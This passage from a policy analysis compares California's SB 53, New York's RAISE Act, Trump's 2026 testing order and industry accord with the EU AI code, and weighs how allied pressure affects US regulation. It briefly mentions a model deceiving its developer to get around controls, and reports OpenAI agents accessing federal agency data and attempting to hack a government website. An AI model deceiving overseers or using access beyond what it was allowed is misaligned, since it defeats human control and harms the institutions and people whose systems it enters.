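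### California, New York and the EU code

Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt at an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025. Brookings called it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, days after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

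Both laws have a lot in common with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The table includes the AI Act's penalties because the code has none.

| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it |
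| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

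American law is stricter in requiring developers to publish frameworks that the EU lets them keep mostly confidential. According to the law firm Freshfields, California also requires developers to report a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so deception that a developer catches before it causes harm might not count.

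Despite these similarities, the documented origins of SB 53 are Californian. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, announced the main amendments to SB 53 on 9 July 2025. The campaign group Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, said the amendments drew on the experts' recommendations. The EU published its final code on 10 July, so Wiener can't have copied the final version, though drafts had been public for months.

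Neither Wiener nor Newsom credited Europe in his main statements about the law. Wiener spoke of "commonsense guardrails", and Newsom presented California as a technology leader filling a gap left by the federal government (IAPP). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and Hochul said that New York's law built on California's. The lack of credit is weak evidence that they didn't borrow from the EU, because a politician who had would have had good reason not to advertise it.

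The European and Californian rules most likely resemble each other because both drew on the policies on severe risks that developers published before and after the Seoul summit. European experts and Californian legislators could each have turned those policies into legal duties without reading the other's work. If so, allied governments did influence American law, mostly through a voluntary promise that Britain and South Korea had obtained from companies.

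### Do companies follow EU commitments worldwide?

Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect predicts that developers will also apply the code's testing and security duties outside Europe. This effect is hard to measure, however, because the leading developers wrote their frameworks before the code existed, and Californian law has separately required them to publish those frameworks since January 2026.

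Launches are easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models that process images from European users, and OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU more than two months after its US launch. Data protection and competition law may explain those decisions better than AI safety does, but they still show that a company can offer different products in Europe while treating risk the same way everywhere.

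The clearest sign of the code's influence came in August 2025, when OpenAI tried to limit regulation in California. It wrote to Newsom proposing that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Bradford expected companies that already follow EU rules to ask their own governments for similar ones, but OpenAI cited its European commitments as a reason for California not to add more rules. California declined the proposal. Under SB 53, developers can comply through equivalent rules only if those rules are federal, and only for incident reporting.

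Researchers could test whether the code changes behaviour outside Europe by looking at models that a developer releases only in the United States or uses only internally. If the developer brings in outside evaluators for those models too, the practice has probably spread beyond what the EU can require.

### Washington turns to testing

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a sharp change of direction. The scheme is voluntary and focuses on models with strong hacking abilities, and officials can't use it to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

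Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The European Commission has never taken a model off the market. The administration was also now asking to see models before release, although it had condemned European "prior approval."

Allies played some part in this change. The Biden administration had announced the American testing institute at the Bletchley summit, alongside Britain's, so Trump's officials inherited staff and methods that grew out of allied cooperation. British and European testers also offered advice to the Trump administration while it was writing its framework. American developers were making proposals at the time too, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked for rules covering all highly capable models, open or closed.

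The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published it in September, when concern about AI was growing (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public therefore could not tell whether it borrowed from the UK or the EU.

### From a "hoax" to a pact

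On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump grouped the idea with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

By 2026, American opponents of AI safety had plenty of people at home to blame and seldom needed to blame foreign governments. Trump blamed Democrats and AI executives, and warned that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. He did not target European governments, though he easily could have, as they were calling for guardrails that same week, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks has attributed the alarm to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former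 Biden officials.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report its main terms. Each company promised to:

- put "robust internal controls" in place;
- have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work;
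- give a committee of its board the job of evaluating the auditors' reports.

The commitments in Trump's AI deal with executives include cybersecurity and biosecurity measures, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called the deal "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. He and the executives agreed that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

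| | September accord | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Legal force | None | Binding |
| Who judges safety | Company boards, with help from auditors | The European Commission |
| Cost of breaking it | Embarrassment | Fines or loss of the market |

Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) also contrasts the American accord with the EU's approach. Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the EU's code. The accord is much easier to sign because it carries no penalties, and it is probably harder for a company to refuse the president in person than to refuse the Commission in writing.

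The outside audits could still be valuable, depending on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but California left them out of SB 53, so on audits the companies accepted more from Trump than from California. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

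Trump didn't present the accord as a change of mind. On the same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Foreign criticism or domestic alarm

Allied criticism was unusually intense between the "hoax" remark and the accord. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing, and Burnham proposed global principles at the UN the same week. Judging only by the timing, they could claim some credit for the accord.

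The contents of the deal suggest that it was a response to domestic pressure. At the same meeting, executives agreed to give more money to schools near their data centres or to take steps to reduce energy costs, because local opposition to the centres had spread across both parties. No foreign government had asked for either measure. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

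Those fears had immediate domestic causes:

- OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to Nextgov.
- Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* described a surge of public attention.
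- OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord.
- In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties.

With congressional elections five weeks away, candidates of both parties were campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The Democrats won both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found that AI decided few races, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the industry's groups did badly. It described strong AI legislation as much more likely, although Trump could still veto it.

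American voters moved towards AI regulation while their president was attacking European digital law. This is evidence against the fear that association with Europe has ruined support for AI regulation in the United States. It doesn't show that Europe helped, since most Americans concerned about their electricity bills would probably have been concerned without hearing from a foreign government.

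### Whether allies help or harm

Supporters of allied pressure can argue that it gives American legislators working examples. A senator who proposes compulsory testing can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic already accept legal duties in Europe and have not left. Foreign rules also make American ones easier to comply with, because a company that has written a risk assessment for European regulators can adapt it for American ones. Allies can also continue work on a subject when the American government has lost interest, as Britain's institute did when it kept testing American models in 2025.

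The opposing view is that each public demand from Europe lets Cruz and others attack a bill as European, which is simpler than arguing about its merits. Supporters of an incident-reporting rule, for example, would then have to defend their patriotism as well as the rule. The harm would be greatest among Republicans, whose votes a lasting federal law would probably need. Republicans also reacted less than Democrats to foreign criticism in the experiments on climate policy.

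Both effects could occur in different settings. Foreign rules seem most useful to officials and lawyers drafting a text, while foreign criticism is most harmful in a televised hearing. In the United States so far, foreign rules have helped modestly, and foreign criticism has done less harm than Cruz's speeches suggest. The moratorium he defended by pointing to Europe lost by 98 votes, and two large states passed frontier AI laws.

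Allied governments have also seldom criticised American AI policy to an American audience. Most of the evidence concerns Americans talking about European law, so it is little help in predicting how voters would react if European leaders began publicly lobbying the new Congress.

Researchers could help separate the two positions by comparing successive drafts of the state laws with the EU's drafts, the companies' policies and the Californian experts' report. Wording in a state law that appeared earlier in an EU draft, and in none of the other sources, would be good evidence of borrowing. Lobbying records and messages between legislators' staff could show whether supporters dropped a provision because it looked European.

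A survey experiment could describe the same testing rule as Californian, European or of no stated origin, and tell some participants that European leaders had urged Congress to adopt it. About 390 people per version would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in support. If the European origin lowered support but the leaders' appeal made no further difference, allies could speak out with little effect on support. If the appeal itself lowered support, they would do better to send technical advice and leave the public argument to Americans.
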